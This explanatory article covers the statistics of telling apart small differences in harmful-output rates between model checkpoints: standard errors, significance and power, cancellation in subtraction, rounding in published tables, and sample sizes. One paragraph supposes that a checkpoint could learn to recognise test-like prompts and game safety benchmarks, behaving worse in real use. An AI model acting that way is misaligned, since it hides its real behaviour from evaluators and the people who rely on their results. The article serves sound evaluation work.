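# Estimating small safety differences between model checkpoints

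## Two checkpoints, two harmful-output rates and the gap between them

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a large language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to generate text, from some point during or after training. Neighbouring checkpoints behave much alike. To find out which is safer, a developer usually gives both the same set of test prompts and counts the harmful answers. The counts tend to be small and close together. The problem of estimating small safety differences is to tell whether a difference between the counts reflects a real difference in behaviour or chance in the choice of prompts and in the answers.

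### Why developers compare checkpoints

One reason developers compare checkpoints is that they have to pick one to release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its checkpoints "snapshots". According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, staff test several snapshots for dangerous capabilities during training, then judge the release candidate by its own results and by the trend across earlier snapshots. Discussing the card for the earlier Claude 4 in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist suspects that the company runs the same evaluations on many snapshots, uses the results to steer training, and releases a checkpoint once it passes enough of them. As nostalgebraist admits, that stopping rule is an inference. If it is right, any released checkpoint is certain to have passed enough evaluations, so the pass is weaker evidence of safety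 than it looks.

Developers also look for regressions, where a newer model does worse than the one before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless answers slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Its election-integrity results were also slightly lower, but "within the margin of error". A third use is to check whether a fix worked, for example by comparing checkpoints from before and after extra training to refuse requests for drug recipes.

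In each case "safer" has a narrow meaning. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built" ("evals" are evaluations). The paper also says these scores help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it and where to direct the next round of safety training.

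### How a harmful-output rate is made

For a stated set of prompts, the harmful-output rate is the share of answers that count as harmful under a stated rule. It depends on the prompts, the answers, the judge and the counting method, so changing any of these can change the rate.

The prompts may be openly harmful, such as a request for instructions on self-harm, or innocent but risky, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single-message test of harmful requests, with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It reports the share of prompts on which the model's response did not help with the harm. The harmful-output rate is 100% minus that share.

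The model then writes its answer, normally by choosing each piece of text at random with probabilities set by its weights. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.

A judge, which may be a person, a written rule or another language model, labels the answers, and the harmful-output rate depends heavily on its threshold. In aiXamine's *Anthropic Red Team* test, GPT-4o scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only a 1 counts as safe. A harmless answer with some slightly toxic content scores 0.5 and therefore counts as unsafe. Anthropic also grades strictly, to see a wider variety of failures. Among the Fable 5.1 answers its grading flagged, many actively discouraged drug use but then gave procedural detail. A judge can also make mistakes, and these may not affect two checkpoints equally.

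Finally, the size of the gap depends on how harmful answers are counted. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) drew three answers to each of 50 harmful requests and measured both the average share of harmful answers and the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the three. Both measures showed a large loss of safety when the researchers embedded a model in a scientific agent, but the size of the loss differed between them. The two measures can differ even for a checkpoint that gives harmful answers 2% of the time on average. If every answer to every prompt has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of prompts will produce at least one harmful answer in three, but if 2% of the prompts always produce harm and the rest never do, the figure stays at 2%. Neither measure accounts for how severe the harm is.

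Suppose two checkpoints, A and B, each answer the same 2,000 prompts once, and a judge labels every answer harmful or harmless.

| Checkpoint | Harmful answers | Harmful-output rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 2,000 | 2.0% | 0.31 points | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| B | 30 of 2,000 | 1.5% | 0.27 points | 1.0% to 2.0% |

The measured gap is 0.5 percentage points, in B's favour. The true gap is the difference between the two underlying rates, which nobody observes. The last two columns of the table show how far each measured rate may be from its underlying rate.

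### The error in a single rate

If the developer had drawn a different 2,000 prompts of the same kind, A would probably not have given exactly 40 harmful answers. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation, and deriving it for a rate takes a few lines.

Score each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let p be the underlying harmful-output rate. The average score is then p. A harmful answer lies 1 − p away from that average and occurs with probability p; a harmless one lies p away and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

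p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For n independent answers the variances add up, so the total number of harmful answers has variance np(1 − p). The rate is that total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root brings the result back to the units of the rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for evaluations that score each answer 0 or 1. Since p is unknown, the evaluator substitutes the measured rate. The standard error is then √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000) = 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points, for A and √(0.015 × 0.985/2,000) = 0.0027, or 0.27 points, for B.

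When harmful answers are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the standard error of their count is roughly the square root of the count. That is about 6 answers for A's 40 and between 5 and 6 for B's 30, while the checkpoints differ by only 10 answers. The standard error of each rate shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

The evaluator can turn a standard error into an interval using the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution. A normal quantity falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% interval for A is 2.0 ± 1.96 × 0.31, or about 1.4% to 2.6%, and the one for B is about 1.0% to 2.0%. If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh prompts and answers, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the underlying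 rate. The overlap between the two intervals does not settle whether the gap is real, because the gap has its own standard error.

The normal approximation breaks down when harmful answers are very few. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents on 70 attacks at a time, points out that with no successful attacks the normal interval runs from zero to zero, as if 70 trials had proved the system perfectly safe. It uses the Wilson interval instead, which contains every rate p that is compatible with the measurement when the standard error is calculated from p rather than from the measured rate. For 0 successes in 70, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 5.2%. For checkpoints A and B, the Wilson intervals are 1.5% to 2.7% and 1.1% to 2.1%, only slightly different from the normal ones. The normal interval is adequate with thirty or forty harmful answers, but with three in 2,000 its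 lower end would fall below zero.

Published rates can be much closer together than those of A and B. Anthropic reports harmless response rates on claude.ai, its consumer service, of 99.53% (± 0.08) for Fable 5.1 and 99.54% (± 0.07) for its predecessor, Fable 5. The gap of 0.01 percentage points is several times smaller than either ± value, so these rates can't be used to rank the two models.

### Significance and power

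A significance test assumes there is no true difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The evaluator decides beforehand what rate of false alarms to accept. This rate, commonly 5%, is called the significance level.

Comparing B with a fixed standard is simpler than comparing it with A, and it shows how a significance test works. Suppose company policy sets the standard at exactly 2.0%, and the evaluator wants to know whether B's underlying rate differs from it. If that rate really were 2.0%, the standard error would be 0.31 points, and the measured rate would fall outside the range from 1.39% to 2.61% by chance about 5% of the time. B would have to give 27 or fewer harmful answers to be significantly below the standard. It gave 30, so the difference is not significant.

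A count above 27 does not show that B merely meets the standard. If B's true rate is 1.5%, a quarter below the 2.0% standard, B will give 27 or fewer harmful answers in only about one run in three. The test's power, which is its probability of detecting a true gap of a given size, is therefore about one third for this gap. Miller plans a worked example around a power of 80%, and 2,000 prompts are far too few to reach that even when B is compared with a fixed standard. Comparing B with A is harder because A's 2.0% is an estimate with its own error.

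A strict significance level makes it rare to report a difference that does not exist, and high power makes it rare to miss a real one. For a given number of prompts and a given true gap, a stricter significance level lowers power.

### Safer on these prompts, on prompts of this kind, or in use

People read a table like the one above as answering at least three questions: whether B is safer than A on these 2,000 prompts, on prompts of this kind, and in use. The measured rates are the same for each question, but the errors that matter are different.

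If the question is only about these 2,000 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from answer noise, the variation that arises because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Miller splits the score on a prompt into the average score the model would get over endless attempts and a random remainder that belongs to the particular answer. If each checkpoint always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the remainder would be zero, and B would be safer on these prompts by 10 answers, barring mistakes by the judge. This narrow question is sometimes the right one, for instance when the prompts are requests that caused trouble in the past and the developer wants to know whether a new checkpoint still fails on them.

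Usually, though, the prompts stand for a wider class, so the rates also contain prompt noise, because another equally suitable set of 2,000 prompts would have given different rates. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of questions. On that assumption, the variance of a score is the variance of the prompts' average scores plus the average variance of scores for answers to the same prompt.

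The formula p(1 − p) includes both prompt noise and answer noise but does not separate them. If every prompt has the same 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer from A, all of the variance is answer noise. If 2% of prompts always draw a harmful answer and the others never do, all of it is prompt noise. In both cases the variance is 0.0196 and the standard error is 0.31 points. Because it includes both kinds of noise, this standard error applies to A's rate on prompts of this kind in general. For A's rate on these 2,000 prompts alone, the standard error is between zero and 0.31 points, and one answer per prompt is not enough to tell where. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent draws, which they are not if their writer produced many of them from one template.

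No standard error computed from the 2,000 answers covers the uncertainty about whether B is safer in use. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares safety evaluations to laboratory experiments. A drug may kill cancer cells in a dish and still fail in an animal because it never reaches the tumour. The dish experiment accurately measured the drug's effect on the cells, which is different from its effect in an animal.

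Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the user's message). Without one, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests and Opus 5 to 96.34%. With claude.ai's system prompts, the order reversed, with Fable 5.1 at 99.53% and Opus 5 at 98.54%. Both gaps are large relative to the stated errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Which model is safer depends on where people use it, and the claude.ai figures don't include the effect of additional safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, that Anthropic applies in production.

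The mix of requests can also change which checkpoint has the lower harmful-output rate. Suppose half of the 2,000 prompts are about drugs and half about weapons, and A gives 36 harmful answers about drugs and 4 about weapons, while B gives 20 and 10. B has the lower overall rate, at 1.5% to A's 2%. But if 90% of harmful requests in practice are about weapons and the rest are about drugs, A's rate would be 0.72% and B's 1.10%.

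The formula also leaves out error from the test setup. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the configuration of the computing environment alone could move scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models. Those evals tested programming rather than safety, and a simple exchange of prompt and answer has fewer parts that can fail. Still, if A and B ran under different settings, the comparison would be unsound even for the 2,000 prompts tested.

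Training may also make test results a less reliable guide to behaviour in use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks it reports. A checkpoint that has learned to recognise test-like prompts could have an accurately counted rate of 1.5% on the test and still behave worse elsewhere. Adding prompts of the same kind would shrink the standard error but would not fix this problem.

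## How far the loss of precision in subtraction carries over

A gap of 0.5 points is much smaller than the two rates it comes from, so an error that is small relative to either rate can be large relative to the gap. Numerical analysts, who study errors in computer arithmetic, call a similar problem catastrophic cancellation. Some of their results apply to harmful-output rates, but others would mislead an evaluator.

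### Catastrophic cancellation

Catastrophic cancellation happens when subtracting good approximations of two nearby numbers gives a very bad approximation of their difference. For example, two planks 300.6 cm and 299.4 cm long measure 301 cm and 299 cm to the nearest mark on a ruler marked only in whole centimetres. Each reading is off by 0.4 cm, a relative error (the error as a share of the true value) of 0.13%. But the readings differ by 2 cm and the planks by only 1.2 cm, so the relative error in the difference is 67%.

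The relative error has grown 500 times, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose the relative error of two numbers a and b is at most ε. The error in a is then at most ε|a| and the error in b at most ε|b|. In the worst case they point in opposite directions and add up to ε(|a| + |b|). As a share of the true difference, that is

ε × (|a| + |b|)/|a − b|.

The fraction is the amplification factor, which is 600/1.2 = 500 for the planks. Zimmermann's *Floating-Point Training Module 2 Math Fundamentals* derives the same ratio for a sum of two products. The ratio becomes large if the products have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes.

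The subtraction itself introduced no error, since 301 − 299 is exactly 2. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and often have to round a result to make it fit. But by Sterbenz's lemma (1974), if a and b are floating-point numbers of the same precision and a ≤ b ≤ 2a, the computer obtains b − a exactly. In Zimmermann's proof, the difference is a whole multiple of the unit in a's last digit and is no larger than a, so it needs no more digits than a has. Boldo's version for software verification tools, in *Exact subtraction*, requires each number to be at most twice the other. The rates of A and B meet that condition, and an evaluator who subtracts the counts, 40 − 30, doesn't need the lemma.

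The loss of precision therefore comes from the inputs. Goldberg (1991) shows this in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* with the expression b² − 4ac from the quadratic formula. With b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28, b² is 11.1556 and 4ac is 11.1264, so the true difference is 0.0292. A machine that keeps three digits rounds the two products to 11.2 and 11.1. It then subtracts them without error and gets 0.1, more than three times the right answer. Goldberg says the subtraction "exposed" an error already introduced in the multiplications. He calls the cancellation benign when the inputs are exact.

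### The standard error of a gap

The inputs to a safety comparison are measured rates, and their errors come mainly from sampling. Write each measured rate as the underlying rate plus an error, e_A for checkpoint A and e_B for checkpoint B. The error in the measured gap is then e_A − e_B, and its square is

(e_A − e_B)² = e_A² + e_B² − 2e_A e_B.

Now average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation. The squared terms become variances, and the average of the product e_A e_B is the covariance of the two errors. It is positive if the two rates tend to come out too high together and too low together, and zero if the errors are unrelated. So

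variance of the gap = variance of A's rate + variance of B's rate − 2 × covariance.

Miller uses this formula to compare two models, and the square root of the result is the standard error of the gap.

Suppose first that A and B had each answered a separate set of 2,000 prompts of the same kind. Their sampling errors would then be independent, so the covariance would be zero. The variances add even though the evaluator subtracts the rates, which gives the gap a standard error of √(0.313² + 0.272²) = 0.415 points. The relative error is 16% for A's rate and 18% for B's, but 83% for the gap. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.3 to 1.3 points, so B could be slightly worse than A.

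The ruler comparison holds so far, since two tolerable measurements have given a poor difference. The amplification factor for A and B is (2.0 + 1.5)/0.5 = 7, which would turn relative errors of 16% and 18% into 117%. That is too pessimistic because it assumes the errors always point in opposite directions. Independent errors point in the same direction about half the time, and then they partly cancel in the difference. If both rates had the same relative error, the right multiplier would be √(2.0² + 1.5²)/0.5 = 5, and multiplying a relative error between 16% and 18% by 5 gives the 83%.

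### Harmless rates give the same gap and the same error

The amplification factor is pessimistic, but its worse defect is that it depends on whether we count harmful or harmless answers. Developers often publish the share of harmless answers, which is 98.0% for A and 98.5% for B. These shares contain the same information as the shares of harmful answers but give a very different factor.

| | As harmful rates | As harmless rates |
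|---|---|---|
| Rates of A and B | 2.0% and 1.5% | 98.0% and 98.5% |
| Relative errors | 16% and 18% | 0.32% and 0.28% |
| Amplification factor | 7 | 393 |
| Size of the gap | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.415 points | 0.415 points |
| Gap divided by its standard error | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Stating the results as harmless rates makes the relative error of each rate more than fifty times smaller, but subtraction then magnifies that error more than fifty times as much, so the two changes cancel. The variance p(1 − p)/n is the same for p = 0.02 and p = 0.98, so the standard error of A's rate is 0.31 points either way.

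Numerical analysts use relative error because a floating-point number keeps the same number of digits whatever its size. Rounding therefore changes it by a roughly constant proportion, and larger numbers bring larger errors into the subtraction. Errors in rates and ruler measurements do not grow in proportion to size in this way. If someone stood both planks on a ten-metre platform and measured from the ground to their tops, the amplification factor would rise from 500 to about 2,170, but the difference would still be wrong by 0.8 cm.

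A more useful number is what Miller calls the z-score, the gap divided by its standard error. For A and B it is 0.5/0.415 = 1.2. If the two checkpoints had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 23% of such comparisons.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a clearer gap. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless answers to 98.76% (± 0.29) of requests that violate the company's policies, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, to 97.27% (± 0.43). The gap is 1.49 points, and if the errors are independent, their combined size is √(0.29² + 0.43²) = 0.52 points. Even on the cautious reading that each ± value is one standard error and not a 95% range, the gap is 2.9 standard errors. It is this clear even though the amplification factor for these two rates is 132, compared with 7 for A and B's harmful rates.

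The wording does change how large a gap looks. Anthropic's online Transparency Hub (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as slightly below Opus 5 on requests that could reinforce disordered eating, with harmless rates of 95.64% and 96.89%. The harmful rates are therefore 4.36% and 3.11%, so the newer model failed 40% more often. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of attacks withstood rises from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79%, in a test where outside content contains malicious instructions. This can be described as a gain of 3.56 points or as an eighteenfold fall in successful attacks. Someone who cares about the number of people harmed may reasonably prefer the ratio. Neither wording changes how certain the measurement is, and to judge that, the reader needs the error of the gap. The same card describes a lower score for hateful content, in a test with images, as "not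 statistically significant", which means the gap is small relative to its error.

### Sampling error and rounding in published tables

Someone who measures the 300.6 cm plank a hundred times with the same ruler will read 301 cm every time, so the average will still be 0.4 cm too long. Sampling error, unlike this rounding error, shrinks as the evaluator adds prompts, but cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A computer can cut its rounding error to a tenth by storing just one more decimal digit.

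Published safety results can contain both kinds of error, because developers sometimes round their rates to two decimals. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reports the share of answers that were not unsafe on StrongReject, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The share was 0.97 for o3 and 0.96 for o4-mini, an apparent gap of one percentage point.

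A printed 0.97 can be anything from 96.5% to 97.5%, and a printed 0.96 anything from 95.5% to 96.5%. The true gap could therefore be as small as 96.5 − 96.5 = 0 points or as large as 97.5 − 95.5 = 2 points. Rounding alone leaves the gap uncertain by up to 100% of its printed size, which is catastrophic cancellation in the literal sense. The choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers add further uncertainty. The older o1 model also scored 0.97, the same as o3, but it may still be further from o3 than o4-mini is. If the unrounded scores were 97.4% for o1, 96.6% for o3 and 96.4% for o4-mini, o1 would be four times as far from o3 as o4-mini is.

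The loss of precision is milder when the gap is wider. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the thinking version, which reasons at length before replying, answered 0.07 of the requests it should have refused, and the non-thinking version answered 0.05. With rounding, the gap is 2 percentage points, give or take 1. When the user added a jailbreak, the rates were 0.02 and 0.00. A rate can't be negative, so this gap is between 1 and 2.5 points. Nine harmful answers to 2,000 prompts would also round to 0.00.

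In such a table, checkpoint A's rate would appear as 0.02. Checkpoint B's rate of 0.015 is exactly halfway between 0.01 and 0.02, so the table would show a gap of either one percentage point or zero, depending on how the software rounds ties.

If unrounded rates are equally likely to fall anywhere between the printed values, the rounding error of one rate has a standard deviation of 1/√12 = 0.29 points, and that of a difference between two rates is √2 times as large, or 0.41 points. This happens to be almost equal to the sampling error of the gap between A and B. Across many pairs of models like these, rounding to two decimals would raise the typical total error from 0.415 to about 0.58 points. Using four times as many prompts would reduce the total only to 0.46, and no number of prompts would reduce it below 0.41.

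Rounding does no harm if the test is small and the reader knows its size. One category in OpenAI's card, extremist propaganda, has only 30 prompts, and o4-mini scored 0.93 on it. The possible scores are 1/30 apart, so 0.93 can only mean 28 out of 30, as a note in the card confirms. The problem there is sampling error, because the score's standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, about fourteen times the rounding error of a third of a point. With 2,000 prompts, however, a harmful-output rate printed as 0.02 could stand for any count from about 30 to about 50.

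Computer designers fixed a version of this mistake long ago by adding a guard digit, an extra digit carried through the subtraction. In Goldberg's example, a machine that keeps three digits drops the last digit of 9.93 before subtracting it from 10.1, and gets 0.2 instead of 0.17. With a guard digit, the answer is exact. IBM thought this important enough to add guard digits to machines it had already built. A developer can do the equivalent by publishing the counts or rounding less. Anthropic reported 98.76% and 97.27%, so rounding can change the gap between them by at most 0.01 points, around a fiftieth of the gap's sampling error.

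### Errors that both measurements share

The amplification factor doesn't depend on whether the two errors have the same cause. Suppose the first centimetre of the ruler has broken off and the carpenter doesn't notice. Both planks measure 1 cm too long, but the difference between them is unaffected. A ruler stretched by 1% is nearly as harmless, since the difference is also wrong by only 1%. Only an error that affects the two readings differently can ruin the comparison.

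It can therefore be certain which of two quantities is larger even when both are poorly known. *Error bars*, a set of machine learning course notes from the University of Edinburgh, describes two models tested on the same 1,000 cases. One model's loss, a penalty for mistakes, is 0.1 lower in every case. Even if the standard error of each model's average loss were 0.5, five times the difference, it would still be clear which model was better. In the variance formula, the covariance term cancels the other two terms entirely.

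Harmful-output rates share errors when both checkpoints answer the same prompts, as A and B did. If the 2,000 prompts happen to include unusually many that tend to draw harmful outputs from both checkpoints, both rates will be too high, and subtracting one from the other will remove much of the excess. Wang (2025) compares this to exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same two scores on a single exam are better evidence of a difference between the students.

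Only the prompt noise can cancel like this. Miller assumes that the random remainder in one model's answer is unrelated to the remainder in the other's, so answer noise contributes nothing to the covariance and stays in the gap in full. With the same prompts, then, the standard error of the gap between A and B depends on how closely their scores go together from prompt to prompt. Miller writes this as

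√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation),

where SE is the standard error of each rate and the correlation runs from 0 for unrelated scores to 1 for scores that rise and fall in perfect proportion. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for A and B would be 0.295 points instead of 0.415.

That value is plausible. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many evaluations the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about equal to the variance of one model's score. If the two models have similar variances, this implies a correlation of about one half. But Wang's worked examples are mostly programming and mathematics tests, where models often fail many of the questions, and the correlation may be quite different when only one answer in fifty is harmful.

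*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the standard error of a difference cannot be calculated from two averages alone, because the correlation can only come from the results on individual items. Someone who has only the published rates for A and B has to use 0.415 points, which is too large if the checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts. This figure can also be too small. If the judge is more lenient towards one checkpoint's style of answer, for example, the resulting error does not cancel, and the formula does not include it.

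### Rewriting the subtraction

Zimmermann's advice on cancellation is to avoid it whenever possible, and numerical analysts often manage this by rearranging a formula. One of Goldberg's examples is x² − y², which is the same as (x − y)(x + y). Take x = 3.35 and y = 3.34 on a machine that keeps three digits:

- The squares are 11.2225 and 11.1556. Both round to 11.2, so x² − y² comes out as 0.
- In the other form, x − y = 0.01 and x + y = 6.69, both without rounding. Their product is 0.0669, the exact answer.

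The rearranged formula still contains a subtraction, but it now happens before any rounding. This works because the inputs are exact. Goldberg warns that if x and y are approximations, x − y may have a huge relative error however carefully the machine computes it. Measured rates are approximations, since they contain errors before any arithmetic begins.

Dividing the rates avoids subtracting nearby numbers, but the result is just as uncertain. B's harmful-output rate is 0.75 times A's. With separate prompts, the relative errors of 16% and 18% combine to 24%, and a 95% interval, calculated on a logarithmic scale, runs from about 0.47 to 1.20. B's rate could therefore be anywhere from less than half of A's to a fifth higher.

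When both checkpoints answer the same prompts, evaluators can rewrite the subtraction by counting only the discordant prompts, those on which exactly one checkpoint gives a harmful answer. Suppose A gives harmful answers to 40 prompts and B to 30, with 25 prompts in common. Then 15 prompts are harmful for A alone and 5 for B alone, so 40 − 30 becomes 15 − 5, and the amplification factor falls from 7 to 2.

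Using the same prompts for both checkpoints had already reduced the error. The separate counts of 15 and 5 supply the covariance that the totals leave out, so the evaluator can calculate how large the remaining error is. Unlike the rearranged formula for x² − y², they do not correct the answer, which is still 10.

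## How many prompts are needed when each checkpoint gets its own

If A and B answer separate prompts, prompt noise does not cancel, and with 2,000 prompts each, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.415 points. That is nearly as large as the 0.5-point gap itself. The most direct way to shrink the error is to collect more answers, and the number needed depends on the significance level, the power and the two rates.

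### The sample-size formula

Let p_A and p_B be the true rates and δ the true gap, and let each checkpoint answer n prompts. The standard error of the measured gap is

s = √([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/n).

At the 5% level, the evaluator reports a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.960s away from zero. Over many repetitions the measured gap follows a bell curve centred on δ. For 80% power, four fifths of that curve must lie beyond the threshold of 1.960s. Four fifths of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.842 standard errors below its mean, so δ has to exceed the threshold by 0.842s:

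δ = 1.960s + 0.842s = 2.802s.

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/δ².

For A and B, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0148 = 0.0344 and δ² is 0.005² = 0.000025, so each checkpoint needs about 10,800 prompts. That makes 21,600 answers in all, more than five times the 4,000 in the example. For 90% power, each checkpoint needs about 14,400 prompts.

With 2,000 prompts per checkpoint, the true gap is only 1.2 standard errors, while significance requires an observed gap of 1.96. The test therefore has about 23% power and would miss the improvement in more than three runs out of four. B has to give about 17 fewer harmful answers than A to reach significance, but the expected difference is only 10, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the gap by at least 60%. In about one run in ten, A would give fewer harmful answers than B and look safer.

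A test with 2,000 prompts per checkpoint is suited to much larger differences. If A's true rate is 2.0%, B's would have to be as low as about 0.94% for the test to have 80% power.

### Smaller gaps and rarer harm

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. Telling a rate of 2.0% from one of 1.75% takes about 46,000 prompts per checkpoint.

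Rarer harm raises the cost in a different way. When harmful answers are rare, p(1 − p) is nearly equal to p, and the formula becomes

n ≈ 7.85 × (p_A + p_B)/δ².

If both rates fall tenfold and their ratio stays the same, the sum p_A + p_B falls tenfold but δ² falls a hundredfold. The evaluator then needs ten times as many prompts, or about 110,000 per checkpoint, to tell 0.2% from 0.15%.

| True rates | Gap | Prompts per checkpoint | Harmful answers to expect |
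|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.5% | 0.5 points | 10,800 | 216 and 162 |
| 2.0% and 1.75% | 0.25 points | 46,000 | 920 and 810 |
| 0.2% and 0.15% | 0.05 points | 110,000 | 220 and 165 |
| 2.0% and 1.0% | 1 point | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.1 points | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |

The last column barely changes between rows with the same ratio. Detecting a fall of one quarter takes about 220 harmful answers from the worse checkpoint and 165 from the better one, whether harm occurs once in fifty answers or once in five hundred. Detecting a fall of one half takes about 47 and 24. An evaluator can therefore start with the number of harmful answers needed, then work out how many prompts it takes to get them.

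For a fixed gap in percentage points, low rates take fewer prompts to compare than rates near 50%, because their variance is smaller. A gap of half a point between two rates near 50% would take about 157,000 prompts per checkpoint, nearly fifteen times as many as A and B need. Comparing rates of rare harm still takes many prompts because the gaps that matter shrink along with the rates.

### How far public test suites fall short

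Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the statistical power of eight public safety suites to detect a drop in harmful answers from 1% in an older model to 0.5% in a newer one. Kaur chose this 50% reduction because it is, according to the paper, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The calculation used 8,000 simulated comparisons for each suite, tested at the 5% significance level.

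None of the suites reached 80% power. Two widely cited collections of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), would detect the halving 22.6% and 18.7% of the time. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. According to Kaur, a two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80% power, and the formula above gives the same number.

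The simulated powers are slightly too high to compare directly with that figure, because they match a one-sided test. Such a test can detect only a fall in the harmful-output rate, so it uses a lower threshold (1.645 standard errors instead of 1.960) and needs 3,679 prompts per model. In a two-sided test, SafetyBench's power would be about 47% and XSTest's about 10%. A one-sided test for improvement is unsuitable for developers who compare checkpoints to catch regressions, because it cannot show that the new checkpoint is worse.

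Only the number of prompts differs between suites in these calculations. The 1% rate is an assumption, and Kaur describes such starting points as "defensible rather than authoritative". The suites at the two ends of the range don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is therefore best read as a table of what can be detected with 250, 400, 520 or 2,100 prompts. The same number of prompts gives more power to detect a halving when the harm is more common. When the older model's rate is 8%, half of the suites have enough power to do so.

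Kaur also warns against judging a suite by its power alone, because showing that one model's rate of harmful answers is low is easier than showing that it is lower than another's. If a model's true rate were 1%, the chance of 299 harmless answers in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Getting no harmful answers on 299 prompts therefore rules out a rate of 1% or more at the 5% level, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts.

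Comparing 299 prompts with several thousand overstates the saving from bounding one model's rate, because 299 prompts are enough only if the model gives no harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of doing that. An 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 1% requires about 2,000 prompts. The one-sided comparison with a second model, whose true rate is 1%, takes 3,679 prompts for each model, or 7,358 answers in total. Bounding one rate therefore takes roughly a quarter as many answers, and the saving comes from comparing with a fixed number, as it does with the company standard of 2.0%.

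Kaur measures the strength of a clean result, one with no harmful answers, by how much more probable it is under one rate than under another. Getting no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so at these lower rates a clean result is almost no evidence of whether the rate has halved.

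### When harmful answers are few

The sample-size formula and most published error bars rely on the normal approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, accepts this approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples but shows that it usually makes error bars far too narrow on smaller ones. The paper's full title puts the cutoff at "a few hundred datapoints".

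For harmful-output rates, even thousands of prompts may be too few for the normal approximation, because its accuracy depends on the number of harmful answers. On 2,000 prompts, a checkpoint with a true rate of 0.1% gives two harmful answers on average, and none in 13.5% of runs. In those runs the 95% normal interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so its coverage across all runs is about 86%. If the true rate is 0.05%, coverage drops to about 63%.

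An exact interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. The usual version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one and a count at least as low each have a probability of at least 2.5%. For three harmful answers in 2,000, the normal interval runs from −0.02% to 0.32% and the exact one from 0.03% to 0.44%. The normal interval is too low at both ends, and the error at the upper end matters more because it makes the checkpoint look safer than the evidence warrants.

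Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact interval for that share is 0.33% to 3.09%, while the normal approximation gives about 0.03% to 2.41%. The staff sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure is a share of prompts, and the card does not give the count needed to calculate the rate per response.

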